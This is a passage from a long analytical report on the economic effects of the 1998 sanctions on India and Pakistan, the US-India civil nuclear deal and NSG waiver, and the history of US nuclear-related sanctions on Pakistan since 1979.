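The Bombay market presumably rose in July because investors took the 98 to 0 vote as a sign that Congress would not keep the other sanctions for long. The exemption was worth almost nothing to India directly, since India had an allocation of only $20 million in American farm credits for that fiscal year and never used it.

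A second measure separates the reactions of foreign investors from those of Indian ones. Some Indian companies' shares also trade in London as certificates called Global Depository Receipts, which normally cost about 10 per cent more than the same shares in Bombay because they save buyers tax and other costs. Three days before India's first test, this premium was 10.49 per cent. It fell to about zero within two weeks of the tests and to about minus 10 per cent in mid-June, then returned to zero after the farm vote and rose above 5 per cent once Washington had eased the sanctions. Bad news about a company or the Indian economy should lower both prices, so the gap between them better reflects worries particular to foreigners. They may have feared a war as well as sanctions.

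Some of the June fall had other causes. The credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded India on 19 June, one day after Washington published its plan. It mainly blamed the slow pace of economic reform but also mentioned the sanctions. The Indian government had just proposed higher import tariffs and a budget that did little to restrain spending while inflation was rising. From the tests to the end of the year, Bombay shares fell about 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the rest of Asia, and they did not recover when Clinton waived the sanctions. Morrow and Carriere therefore concluded that economic policy and a fragile governing coalition caused most of the damage, and that the sanctions were a significant but smaller cause.

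The effects on individual projects were more visible. The US Export-Import Bank froze support for about $500 million of pending exports to India, and estimated that a longer ban might have affected another $3.5 billion. Boeing had to delay a sale of airliners. The energy company Enron could not complete financing for the second phase of its power plant at Dabhol, south of Bombay. Both deals went ahead after the waivers. Enron's lenders included Japan's export credit agency, although the Japanese government had cancelled its development loans to India.

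### Pakistan depended on the IMF

Pakistan was already short of foreign currency before it tested. In October 1997 it had agreed to a reform programme with the IMF in return for a $1.56 billion loan, and about $1.2 billion of that was still unpaid in April 1998. Its reserves were $1.4 billion, less than two months of imports at the previous year's rate, and it needed about $2 billion of net inflows during 1998 to avoid running them down or importing less. After the tests, the United States and its allies blocked the IMF's next payment and a World Bank loan tied to the same programme.

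Investors expected this and left before the institutions had formally decided anything. New private money almost stopped coming. By early November the reserves had fallen to $458 million, barely enough for three weeks of imports. On the open market the rupee fell from 45 to the dollar in early May to 63 in mid-July, losing 28 per cent of its value. At the end of the year it was still 16 per cent below its level before the tests. The government cut its growth forecast for the fiscal year beginning in July 1998 from 6 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting firm, expected only 1.6 per cent.

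Other lenders also waited for the IMF. The Islamic Development Bank had arranged a $1.5 billion rescue package, mostly from Arab banks, but made it conditional on Pakistan settling its differences with the United States and the IMF. By September the bank could offer only $200 million of its own money. By late 1998 Pakistan was more than $1.5 billion behind on its debt payments.

India could wait out the sanctions because it had large reserves and no IMF programme to lose. Its capital controls also made it harder for investors to pull their money out quickly. Pakistan had a fully convertible currency and relied on loans that pay out within a year or two, so a decision in Washington could empty its treasury within months. The American sanctions would have done much less on their own, because the United States had cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1990 and its export finance agencies had only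 just reopened there when Pakistan tested its weapons.

Pakistan's government added to the damage on 28 May when, hours after the first tests, it froze all foreign currency accounts in the country to prevent a run on the banks. Pakistanis abroad immediately stopped sending money home, cutting off a major source of dollars. The sanctions were still partly responsible, since the government reportedly froze the accounts because it expected sanctions to drive investors away. Even before the tests, the IMF programme had also required Pakistan to cut spending and imports.

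Javed and Ahmed (1999), two economists in Islamabad, used a different method in *The Response of Karachi Stock Exchange to Nuclear Detonation*. They modelled 998 days of trading between April 1995 and June 1999, allowing for turbulent days tending to cluster. They found that daily returns were 2.7 percentage points below normal between 12 and 28 May, which adds up to more than a quarter of the market's value over about a dozen trading days. This fall came after India's tests but before Pakistan's, when no government had yet punished Pakistan. Javed and Ahmed think investors were already sure that Pakistan would test and suffer for it, although India's tests had also raised fears of war.

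Javed and Ahmed found no significant change in average returns after Pakistan's tests, only more trading and more volatility. This seems to contradict Morrow and Carriere, who calculated that by mid-July the Karachi market had fallen 34 per cent more than the rest of Asia. The results probably differ because Javed and Ahmed averaged over thirteen months, which included both the crash to a record low in July and the later recovery.

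### Why the Trade Commission found so little

The Trade Commission concluded that the American sanctions had a "relatively minimal" effect on India and probably no large effect on Pakistan. It used a computer model of world trade to estimate what the sanctions would cost if Washington imposed them again. Its economists modeled the sanctions as limits on American exports and found that Japan, Europe and the rest of Asia would replace most of the lost goods.

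The model left out the bans on bank lending, export finance and military aid, as well as the IMF, so its figure for Pakistan excludes the main cause of the country's crisis. The database did not list Pakistan separately, so the Commission assigned Pakistan 64 per cent of the cost to a group of South Asian countries. Its report also cites an estimate by the Institute for International Economics, a Washington research body, which counted lost American aid at 90 per cent of its value but lost export finance at only 10 per cent. Indian officials gave higher figures, including one of $1.14 billion from the trade ministry, later reported by the news agency AFP.

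| Who estimated | What the estimate covers | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. International Trade Commission | Limits on American exports, and lost farm credits | $320 million | $57 million |
| Institute for International Economics | Lost American aid and finance | $554 million in 1998 | $405 million a year, 1991–98 |
| Indian government, June 1998 | Overall yearly cost | $1.5 billion | – |
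| Indian trade ministry | Cost of the measures | $1.14 billion | – |

The highest figure for India is only about 0.4 per cent of its GDP. The Indian government's estimate appeared less than three weeks after the sanctions began, so it was a forecast. The Institute for International Economics' figure for Pakistan mostly measures older American sanctions.

The Commission also noted that Pakistan's economy grew by 5.4 per cent in 1998 despite the sanctions. That figure probably refers to the fiscal year that ended in June 1998, only a month after the tests, because it nearly matches the 5.3 per cent that Morrow and Carriere give for that year. If so, it is almost no evidence of the sanctions' effect.

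The two studies also differed in scope. The Commission examined the likely effect of American sanctions, while Morrow and Carriere measured the effect of the whole coalition that Washington had organised. Japan cut its own aid and might have opposed the loans even without American pressure. If so, Washington was less responsible for Pakistan's crisis.

### What years of sanctions might have done

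The main economic sanctions lasted about six months. Morrow and Carriere did not try to judge their effect on policy because Washington eased them too quickly, and the Commission thought the period too short for an empirical study of their economic effects. But investors did not know in May and June that relief would come so soon. FindLaw's *U.S. Sanctions on India and Pakistan Following Nuclear Tests*, a legal briefing from mid-1998, called it almost certain that the sanctions would last several years. The early falls in share prices therefore show roughly what investors expected long sanctions to cost, though fear may have led them to overestimate.

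The direct cost to India would have grown slowly, reaching the economy only after several years, as old World Bank and Japanese loans ran out and no new ones replaced them. It was also limited, because all the official aid that India received in the fiscal year after the tests came to $2.7 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its GDP, and the G8 had exempted loans for basic needs. The loss of private investment is harder to estimate. It might have grown if companies had gone on losing export finance, or shrunk if they had found other lenders, as Enron did.

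Later research covers longer periods but does not isolate the effect of these sanctions. Mayberry (2023), in *The Economic Cost of A Nuclear Weapon*, compared Pakistan with a "synthetic" Pakistan, a weighted mix of other countries whose income had tracked Pakistan's before 1973. He found that income per head over the next 25 years was on average 27.8 per cent lower than it would have been without the weapons programme, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Pakistan synthetic control estimate of the day* (2022). His figure includes the cost of the programme itself, and his data stop in 1997, the year before the sanctions. Pakistan had also lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in 1971, which makes the comparison with earlier years less reliable. Salleh, Khalid and Premaratne (2025), in *The Ripple Effects of Economic Sanctions*, studied Pakistan, Iran, Russia and Cuba from 1990 to 2022. They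 found that sanctions restricted trade and raised unemployment, but that income per head rose as the countries found new trading partners. The sanctions on the four countries differed so much that this result is weak evidence about the effect of a blocked IMF loan.

The blocked IMF money was by far the most painful of the 1998 penalties for Pakistan, but the lenders could not safely withhold it for long. Pakistan could not have endured years of the sanctions without a general default or a change of policy, and the governments blocking its loans were not prepared to let it default. As its finances worsened, the G7 agreed to let the IMF resume talks, and in January 1999 the fund approved $575 million, with the United States abstaining. Morrow and Carriere also point out that a country in this position can threaten to stop repaying its earlier loans from the same institutions.

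## How India won an exemption from nuclear trade rules

After President Bush waived the last of the test sanctions in September 2001, India still could not buy reactors or uranium from most of the countries that sold them, because of a rule that predated the 1998 tests. In 1992 the NSG had agreed that its members should supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The rule applied to India because the NPT classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains, and India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors. American law had set a similar condition since 1978.

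Suppliers had found ways around these rules. *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact*, a 2010 review by Squassoni, a former congressional analyst, reports that the United States quietly helped other countries send fuel to the reactors it had built at Tarapur after it stopped sending fuel itself. France supplied Tarapur until the 1992 rule, and China did so from 1994 until it joined the NSG in 2004. But India's power stations and bomb programme both depended on its own scarce uranium, and by 2008 the shortage had sharply reduced the electricity that its civilian reactors produced. The ban on nuclear trade therefore probably hurt India more as its demand for electricity grew.

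### An offer on India's terms

On 18 July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would end the ban (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, 2005). Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that normally gives inspectors wider access. India would continue its moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for bombs. It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce that material, to countries that lacked it, and it would bring its export controls into line with the NSG's. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to persuade other governments to change the international rules.

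The United States had dropped most of its 1998 demands, including that India sign the test-ban treaty. In *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, Perkovich (2010) writes that the deal's supporters had persuaded Bush to tell his negotiators not to constrain India's strategic capabilities. India gave up little by promising to work towards a fissile material treaty, because both governments knew that the talks would take years and they disagreed about whether the treaty should include verification.

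Bush's motives had little to do with non-proliferation. *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads* (Warburg, 2012), which draws on interviews with former officials and congressional staff, traces the idea to 2001, when several State Department officials argued that a nuclear-armed democracy would be a valuable partner in Asia. Many of them saw India as a counterweight to China, though Condoleezza Rice, Bush's secretary of state from 2005, denied in her memoir that this was the main reason. Bush also wanted allies during the unpopular wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. And Rice had told Pakistan it could have advanced American fighter aircraft, so her diplomats needed something to offer India.

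The negotiators were still deadlocked on the day of the summit and argued in a room near the Oval Office while the two leaders met. The Indians refused to explicitly pledge never to test again and kept many facilities closed to inspectors. "The Indians were incredibly greedy that day," one American negotiator later told the *Washington Post*, adding that they were getting 99 per cent of what they asked for. Warburg thinks the Americans gave way because Bush had already decided to deal with India on India's terms.

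The next day Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns told reporters that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state. Ten days later Singh assured his parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Both were right, and India would get most of the trading rights of a nuclear-weapon state without being recognised as one.

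### The Hyde Act and the 123 agreement

Bush first asked Congress to approve a trade agreement with India before it had been written. Congress refused, but in 2006 it passed the Henry J. Hyde Act, which let the president exempt an agreement with India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. The House had passed its version 359 to 68 and the Senate its own 85 to 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (June 2012). Before any agreement could take effect, the president had to certify that India had a credible plan for separating its facilities, that the IAEA had approved new safeguards, and that India was following the export rules. The NSG also had to agree by consensus to an exception. Congress kept the right to vote again on the finished agreement.

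The lobbying for the deal resembled the campaign against the 1998 sanctions but was larger. General Electric and Westinghouse representatives visited members of Congress whose states might gain work, and lobbyists talked of $150 billion in sales and 27,000 American jobs. Indian-American donors held fundraisers for senior senators, and the India caucus had grown to 187 members. The administration presented the deal to Democrats partly as a way to reduce India's use of coal. Warburg thinks many members had doubts but didn't want to be blamed for wrecking relations with India.

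Any country that buys American reactors or fuel needs a "123 agreement", named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that sets the terms. India and the United States announced the text of theirs in July 2007. It lets India reprocess spent American-supplied fuel, which separates out the plutonium, in a new plant under IAEA inspection. Until then the United States had given general consent to reprocessing only to Japan and the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community. The agreement also obliges the United States to help India find other suppliers if American fuel stops. It has no clause ending trade automatically if India tests a nuclear weapon, though either side can withdraw on a year's notice. Rice told Congress that such a clause would be a "poison pill", and she was probably right that the Indian parliament would have rejected it.

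The deal then stalled for a year in Delhi. Singh's coalition depended on the votes of communist and other left-wing parties, which thought the deal gave the United States too much influence over India. They withdrew their support in July 2008, when Singh took the draft safeguards agreement to the IAEA. He narrowly won a vote of confidence on 22 July, and on 1 August the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus.

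### What India opened and what it kept

India decided which facilities to call civilian, and the IAEA agreement covers whatever India chooses to put on the list. The Congressional Research Service describes the main items in the separation plan:

| | What India offered | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14 of 22 under inspection by 2014, six of which were already under it | Eight closed to inspectors |
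| Other plants | Some fuel factories, nine research facilities and three heavy-water plants declared civilian | Fast breeder reactors, enrichment plants, nearly all reprocessing, three heavy-water plants and the main plutonium-producing research reactors |
| Bomb material | Support for a future treaty | Freedom to go on producing it |
| Testing | A voluntary moratorium | Freedom to end it |
| Exports | NSG and missile-technology export rules | Nothing of note |

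India also does not have to open future reactors to inspection unless it wants foreign fuel or equipment for them. Its Additional Protocol, signed in 2009, requires little more than information about its nuclear exports and leaves out most of the powers inspectors have in other countries.

Under another reservation, in the preamble to the safeguards agreement, India may take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign suppliers cut off their fuel. India has not defined the phrase. Critics feared that it would let India withdraw reactors from inspection, but the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, replied that the agreement's specific clauses on termination override its preamble. Perkovich criticized ElBaradei for welcoming the deal on the day it was announced, before anyone had settled how many reactors India would open to inspection.

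### Three days in Vienna

The NSG had 45 members in 2008, and any one of them could have blocked the exemption because the group still followed the consensus rule that Kissinger had promised France. When the members first discussed the American draft, on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected that it undermined the NPT. They wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested again, and they wanted to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. Almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 amendments, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. India demanded a "clean" exemption, without conditions.

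The members met again on 4 September. According to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008), a supporter's account written two days after the talks, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and Japan supported the waiver, and only seven countries had not agreed to it by the end of the first day. On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reaffirmed the moratorium and India's other promises in a statement. The talks went on until half past two the next morning. Rice spent the night telephoning foreign governments, and Bush reportedly called President Hu Jintao of China, whose diplomats had been encouraging the resistance. The Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, and on 6 September the group adopted the exemption by consensus.

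Austria's government explained that it had secured a formal pledge from India to keep its commitments and its moratorium (China Daily, 2008). This can't be the whole explanation, because Mukherjee had only repeated existing Indian policy. The day before his statement, a spokesman for India's governing party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if the national interest required it. But the pledge gave the holdouts a respectable reason to stop resisting. They had also won small changes to the text and expected the NSG to restrict sales of enrichment technology soon afterwards through a rule that applied to all buyers.

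Diplomats and members of parliament from some of the smaller states told Perkovich more bluntly that their leaders and companies feared political and commercial penalties from the United States, France, Russia and India. They said they would readily have joined a country as influential as Germany if it had demanded tougher terms. But Germany did not want Indian officials to pass over German firms for contracts. Perkovich opposed the terms of the deal and does not name these people, but other diplomats told Reuters much the same on the day of the decision. One said that many members had felt pressured by the Americans, and that "complete silence" had greeted the decision.

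### What would happen after another Indian test

The members could agree on the waiver partly because they left open the hardest question, which was what would happen if India broke its commitments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists these commitments, including the moratorium, and bases the exemption on them, but it does not provide for trade to end if India breaks them. If any member thinks that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the group will meet and act under paragraph 16 of its guidelines. That paragraph covers nuclear explosions and allows members to cut off supplies, but only by consensus, so a single country with reactors to sell could keep trade open.

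New Zealand declared that an Indian nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan said the "logical consequence" would be to end trade. Kimball (2008), who led the campaign against the deal at the Arms Control Association, predicted that most suppliers would stop trading with India at once. Lewis (2008), in *India Gets NSG Waiver*, saw a possible "trainwreck". Indian officials believed they had won fuel reserves and market access that would soften the consequences of a test, while NSG members believed India had made a political promise not to test and that they could isolate it if it did.

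American law is clearer about the consequences of a test, which would end American nuclear exports to India unless the president intervened. The Hyde Act also makes it American policy to urge other suppliers to stop. In January 2008 the Bush administration told a House committee that its fuel promises were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a test. It asked the committee not to publish its answers, and their release on 2 September embarrassed Singh, whose opponents accused him of telling Indians the opposite.

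Perkovich argued that the threat of a cut-off would weaken with every shipment, because India could store foreign fuel and companies building reactors there would press their governments not to stop the work. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so nobody has had to choose between the two readings of the waiver. The moratorium is poor evidence that the deal restrained India, since India had already observed it for seven years when Bush and Singh met.

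### How Congress came to approve the agreement

Congress had made American nuclear trade with India depend on an NSG decision because some members feared that the administration would bypass the group. The condition backfired. Once the NSG had lifted its restrictions, French and Russian companies could sell to India, and the administration argued that a refusal by Congress would only shut out American companies. Warburg calls this a fait accompli that the White House created and presented to Congress.

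Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September. The law gave Congress at least 30 days to examine it, but members waived the delay because they wanted to go home to campaign for the November elections. The House approved the agreement by 298 to 117 on 27 September, after about an hour of debate. The Senate approved it by 86 to 13 on 1 October, after rejecting an amendment stating that trade would end if India tested. The bill's managers had argued that existing law already made this clear. Howard Berman, a sceptic who chaired the House committee, let the bill through after Rice promised to seek an NSG ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT.

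### The arguments for and against

Supporters started from the fact that India was not going to disarm. As Srivastava pointed out, the NPT's members could not realistically admit India as a nuclear-weapon state, and India would not join as anything else. The choice was therefore between inspecting six of India's power reactors and inspecting 14, plus any it built later. He expected inspections eventually to cover about 90 per cent of Indian facilities.

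India had also not sold its nuclear technology to other countries, whereas A.Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme, had supplied Iran and North Korea. The analyst Ashley Tellis, one of the deal's architects, argued that this restraint depended entirely on Indian governments, which could change their minds. He thought it was worth making concessions to get India to commit to it formally.

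India's record was good but had flaws. With its 1974 explosion, India broke promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear help peacefully, and the State Department delayed answering questions from Congress about alleged Indian help to Iran's missile programme until hours before a key vote. Part of what India promised in return for the exemption was already compulsory, because a UN Security Council resolution had required every state to control such exports since 2004.

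Critics objected to the exemption's effect on other NPT members. Most of them had given up nuclear weapons and expected access to nuclear trade in return, while India now had both. Perkovich counted 146 NPT members that were outside the NSG and so had no vote on the exemption. Inspecting 14 reactors also does not limit India's arsenal, because India can make bomb material in the others. The inspections can only help ensure that foreign uranium does not go into bombs, and importing that uranium frees Indian uranium for weapons.

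Both sides had a point, and they disagreed mainly about whether a better deal was possible. Perkovich thought the exemption would have been a gain for disarmament if India had signed the test-ban treaty and stopped making bomb material. Warburg, who supported closer relations with India, thought the Bush administration should have held out for more, though he accepted that India's politics ruled out some demands. India's fuel shortage gave Washington leverage, but Bush hardly used it because he wanted to finish the deal before he left office.

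### Uranium arrived, but American reactors did not

Uranium suppliers quickly made deals with India. The French company Areva sold it 300 tonnes under a deal signed in December 2008, and Russia agreed in February 2009 to supply 2,000 tonnes. Kazakhstan also signed an agreement that winter. Canada agreed to nuclear trade with India in June 2010, and Australia later dropped its objections. By 2015 the steady flow of uranium was the most significant gain from the India-US deal, according to *India-US Nuclear Deal*, an assessment by IDSA, a defence research institute in Delhi.

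As critics had feared, India no longer has to choose between electricity and weapons when it allocates its own uranium. Outsiders can't easily tell how many more bombs it has made as a result, because India does not publish its output of weapons plutonium. India also continued to develop, without inspections, its fast breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more plutonium than it uses. The reactor achieved its first sustained chain reaction in April 2026, South Asian Voices reported.

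Reactor sales fell short of expectations. India told Washington in September 2008 that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, but in August 2010 its parliament passed a law that made suppliers as well as operators liable for accidents. Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. American companies would not sell on those terms, and France and Russia also had concerns. An agreement for six Westinghouse reactors came only in 2016, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy the next year. Local protests, which grew after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, slowed other projects.

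In December 2025 India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which repealed the liability law and allowed private companies to build and own nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Under draft rules published in August 2026, the government would license a foreign design only if the regulator in its home country had approved it and a reactor of that design was already running somewhere. Operators would have to hold insurance or other financial security against accidents (Jacob, *SHANTI Act draft rules set operator liability, financial safeguards*, 2026). That month the American nuclear industry was preparing detailed comments (The New Indian Express, *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India*, 2026).

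India has about 8.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and wants 100 by 2047, according to *India opened the reactor, not the fuel* (Sahdev and Das, 2026). The government has kept enrichment and reprocessing for itself. So for most of the time since 2008, India's own law and the economics of reactors have hindered foreign reactor sales to India more than any nuclear sanction has.

The United States still got much of what Bush had wanted. By 2012 its military sales to India had risen from very little to nearly $10 billion, and it later named India a "major defense partner". The deal largely succeeded as a way to win a friend in Asia, but it did much less for non-proliferation, which was the purpose of the trade ban.

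### Enrichment technology and the export-control groups

The NSG did tighten one rule in June 2011, when it agreed that a country must belong to the NPT, in good standing, to receive enrichment or reprocessing technology. India was plainly the main country affected, and its foreign minister, Krishna, had to reassure parliament. In his *Suo Moto Statement in Lok Sabha*, he argued that the 2008 exemption still governed trade with India, and quoted American, French and Russian assurances that the new rule did not detract from it. He added that India had mastered both technologies anyway. The holdouts of 2008 had therefore obtained their ban three years late, and the main sellers had indicated to India that they would not apply it strictly. Even so, no supplier is known to have sold India this technology.

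India also wanted to join the groups that write such rules. In November 2010 the Obama administration backed its membership of four: the NSG, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) and the Australia Group (chemical and biological materials). India joined the missile group in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. It also applied to the NSG in 2016, but that bid stalled. China insisted that the members first agree on how to treat applicants outside the NPT. All four groups admit members by consensus, and China belongs only to the NSG, so it could not block India from the other three.

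India now helps to enforce controls that its officials used to denounce, which gives some support to the claim that it would be better inside the rules. This is weaker evidence that the deal changed India's behaviour, because India had already adopted most of the controls before it joined, and Squassoni judged after five years that its conduct had "neither improved nor worsened".

### Who else used the precedent

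In early 2006, before India had its exemption, Russia told the NSG that it would send fuel to Tarapur, in breach of the guidelines. This was days before Bush flew to Delhi to settle the separation plan. The United States had already announced that it wanted to change the rules, so it was in a poor position to insist on them.

China's sales to Pakistan are the most serious case. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it said it would keep supplying projects it had already agreed to, including two power reactors at Chashma. By 2010 it was planning two more there. Rice had told senators in 2006 that China would need the NSG's consent for additional reactors and would not get it. China never obtained an exemption like India's. It treated the new reactors as part of its earlier cooperation with Pakistan and built them, then built two larger ones near Karachi. Other members objected but did not stop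 it.

China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme for decades before the Indian deal, and might have sold the reactors without that deal. But the deal made it harder to object to the sale, because the United States had just spent three years persuading the same governments to make an exception for its own partner.

North Korea and Iran also cited India. In July 2008 a North Korean diplomat told an American that his country expected to receive a promised nuclear plant before it finished disarming. When the American objected that this contradicted non-proliferation principles, the diplomat answered, "You did it for India." The exemption was useful in an argument, but North Korea had tested a bomb almost two years before the NSG acted, and Iran's enrichment programme was older than the deal. Perkovich cites an unnamed official for one example of a more direct effect, in which a government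 delayed adopting the Additional Protocol because it resented India's treatment.

At the NPT's review conference in May 2010, the 118 states of the Non-Aligned Movement also complained that a country outside the treaty now enjoyed more benefits than its members. They asked the conference to require full-scope safeguards for "existing or new" supply arrangements. American diplomats had the word "existing" removed to protect the deal with India, so the conference reaffirmed the old rule for every country except India.

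No other country has obtained an exemption since. In 2007 Israel, which had never signed the NPT either, circulated proposals for general criteria that it and India could both meet, but the NSG did not adopt them. Pakistan began asking for the same treatment as India in March 2006, but the Bush administration refused because of Khan's black market. India offered suppliers a large market and a possible partner against China, and neither Israel nor Pakistan could offer anything comparable.

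## Sanctions on Pakistan from 1979 to today

Pakistan's market was less attractive to foreign suppliers than India's, but Pakistan shares a long border with Afghanistan. The United States has relied on that border twice, to arm the fighters who resisted the Soviet occupation in the 1980s and to supply its own troops from 2001. At other times it has needed Pakistan much less. Since 1979 the United States has twice cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme and twice restored it. Because the same two countries were involved throughout while circumstances changed, this history is a rough test of what makes a government enforce its sanctions.

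### The cut-off of 1979 and the Soviet invasion

In the late 1970s Pakistan was secretly building a uranium-enrichment plant at Kahuta with dual-use equipment that A.Q. Khan and his network had bought abroad. Carter administration officials recognised that export controls could not stop enough of the purchases, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, a collection of declassified papers. They pressed Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and then the general who overthrew him, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, over the plant, and asked allies and China to do so too, but work on it continued. In 1979 Carter found Pakistan in violation of the Symington Amendment, the 1976 law on enrichment trade, and most American aid stopped.

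In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001), Congress waived the Symington Amendment for Pakistan in 1981 on national security grounds, although Pakistan had not given up its enrichment plant. Between 1982 and 1990 American aid depended on presidential waivers. About 40 per cent of it was non-repayable credit for buying arms, and only Israel and Egypt received more such credit.

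### Promises about enrichment

The Reagan administration still tried privately to limit the programme. In the mid-1980s Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, which is enough for power stations but far below what a bomb needs. The National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* describes this limit as a "red line".

Officials also hoped that arms sales would give them influence. Pakistan wanted its F-16 fighters to carry the same radar as the most advanced American model. The CIA's leaders warned that Pakistan would probably share the technology with China. Secretary of State George Shultz and others replied that refusing would make Pakistan less willing to listen on nuclear matters, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

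Pakistan broke its promises to limit its nuclear programme, but US aid continued. Shultz told Reagan in December 1982 that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" about keeping uranium enrichment below 5 per cent.

By then Congress had passed the Pressler Amendment of 1985, which applied only to Pakistan. It banned most aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. This test was looser than the one Reagan had set in private, because Pakistan could enrich uranium to any level and still pass if it had not made a device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan every year until 1990. Some officials later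 acknowledged in interviews that they knew at the time of the 1989 certification that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines.

In December 1988, as the Afghan war wound down, MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) argued that the Soviet presence had "virtually guaranteed Reagan's blind eye" to the nuclear programme. It predicted the next president would examine the programme much more closely and come under pressure to cut aid. Soviet troops left in 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify Pakistan.

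The forecast is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it does not settle why Bush acted. Pakistan's programme had also advanced, and by 1990 he may have been unable to sign the statement honestly. The 1989 certification does not favour either explanation, because aid continued that year despite both officials' doubts about the programme and the Soviet withdrawal.

### Twenty-eight aircraft

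The Pressler Amendment ended new economic aid and all government-to-government arms sales. It also stopped the delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered and partly paid for. Pakistan had received neither the aircraft nor a refund by late 1998, when Clinton agreed to pay $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods. Hathaway notes that Congress accepted the settlement almost without dissent. But in October 2001 the Pentagon was still working out what it owed, and Pakistan still hoped for the planes.

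The dispute lasted so long partly because of how Congress had written the law. To get its aid back under the original terms, Pakistan would have had to give up whatever device it had. Washington could offer nothing in return for a smaller step, such as a limit on enrichment. In 1995 Congress loosened the law with the Brown Amendment, which exempted most economic aid but left the military ban in place. A State Department official told Wagner in 2001 that the lack of American spare parts had had "a strong impact" on Pakistan's armed forces. Pakistan kept its nuclear programme anyway and tested in 1998.

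Pakistan also faced two penalties unrelated to nuclear weapons. It fell behind on its debts to the United States in late 1998, and American law denies aid to countries in arrears. General Pervez Musharraf's coup in October 1999 then triggered a law that bans aid to any country whose army has deposed an elected head of government. By the summer of 2001, American aid consisted mainly of refugee relief, help against the drug trade and an education programme.

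### Five weeks in 2001

Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September 2001, and the other obstacles to aid soon fell, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 24 September the United States rescheduled $379 million of Pakistan's debt, enough to clear its arrears. Two days later the IMF found Pakistan eligible for the last $135 million of a $600 million loan. On 28 September Bush used an emergency power to give Pakistan $50 million despite the ban on aid after a coup, and he used the power again on 16 October.

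The coup ban was the hardest to remove, because the law required Bush to certify that Pakistan had restored democracy, and Musharraf had declared himself president in June. Congress changed the law. The new act, signed on 27 October, let Bush lift the ban if he found that aid would help Pakistan's "transition to democratic rule" and the fight against terrorism. One House aide told Wagner that since the attacks Congress's attitude had been "to give the administration what it asks for". Bush and Congress had taken five weeks to remove penalties that dated back as far as 1979.

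In return Pakistan opened its roads and airspace to American forces going to Afghanistan and supported their operations. The Pentagon repaid it from a budget called Coalition Support Funds. These payments are not technically aid, so the military share of what Pakistan received depends on whether one counts them. The figures in Kronstadt (2023), in *Pakistan and Pakistan-U.S. Relations*, cover the fiscal years 2002 to 2022:

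| Type of payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement for military support | $14.6 billion | 42% |
| Security aid | $8.4 billion | 24% |
| Economic and humanitarian aid | $11.9 billion | 34% |
| Total | $34.9 billion | 100% |

About two-thirds of the money was therefore military. Without the reimbursements, security aid was about 41 per cent of the remaining $20.3 billion. The totals exclude any covert payments.

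With permission from Congress, Pakistan used some of the economic aid to cancel $1.5 billion of its debt to the United States. It also became a large buyer of American arms again, signing agreements worth nearly $4.34 billion between 2002 and 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Arms Sales to Pakistan*.

### The Khan network

In 2004 Khan's sales of enrichment technology to Iran and Libya became public. The sales were arguably a worse offence against non-proliferation than Pakistan's own tests, because they helped other governments towards a bomb. Musharraf put Khan under house arrest. The same year Bush made Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a status that gives a country privileged access to military cooperation with the United States.

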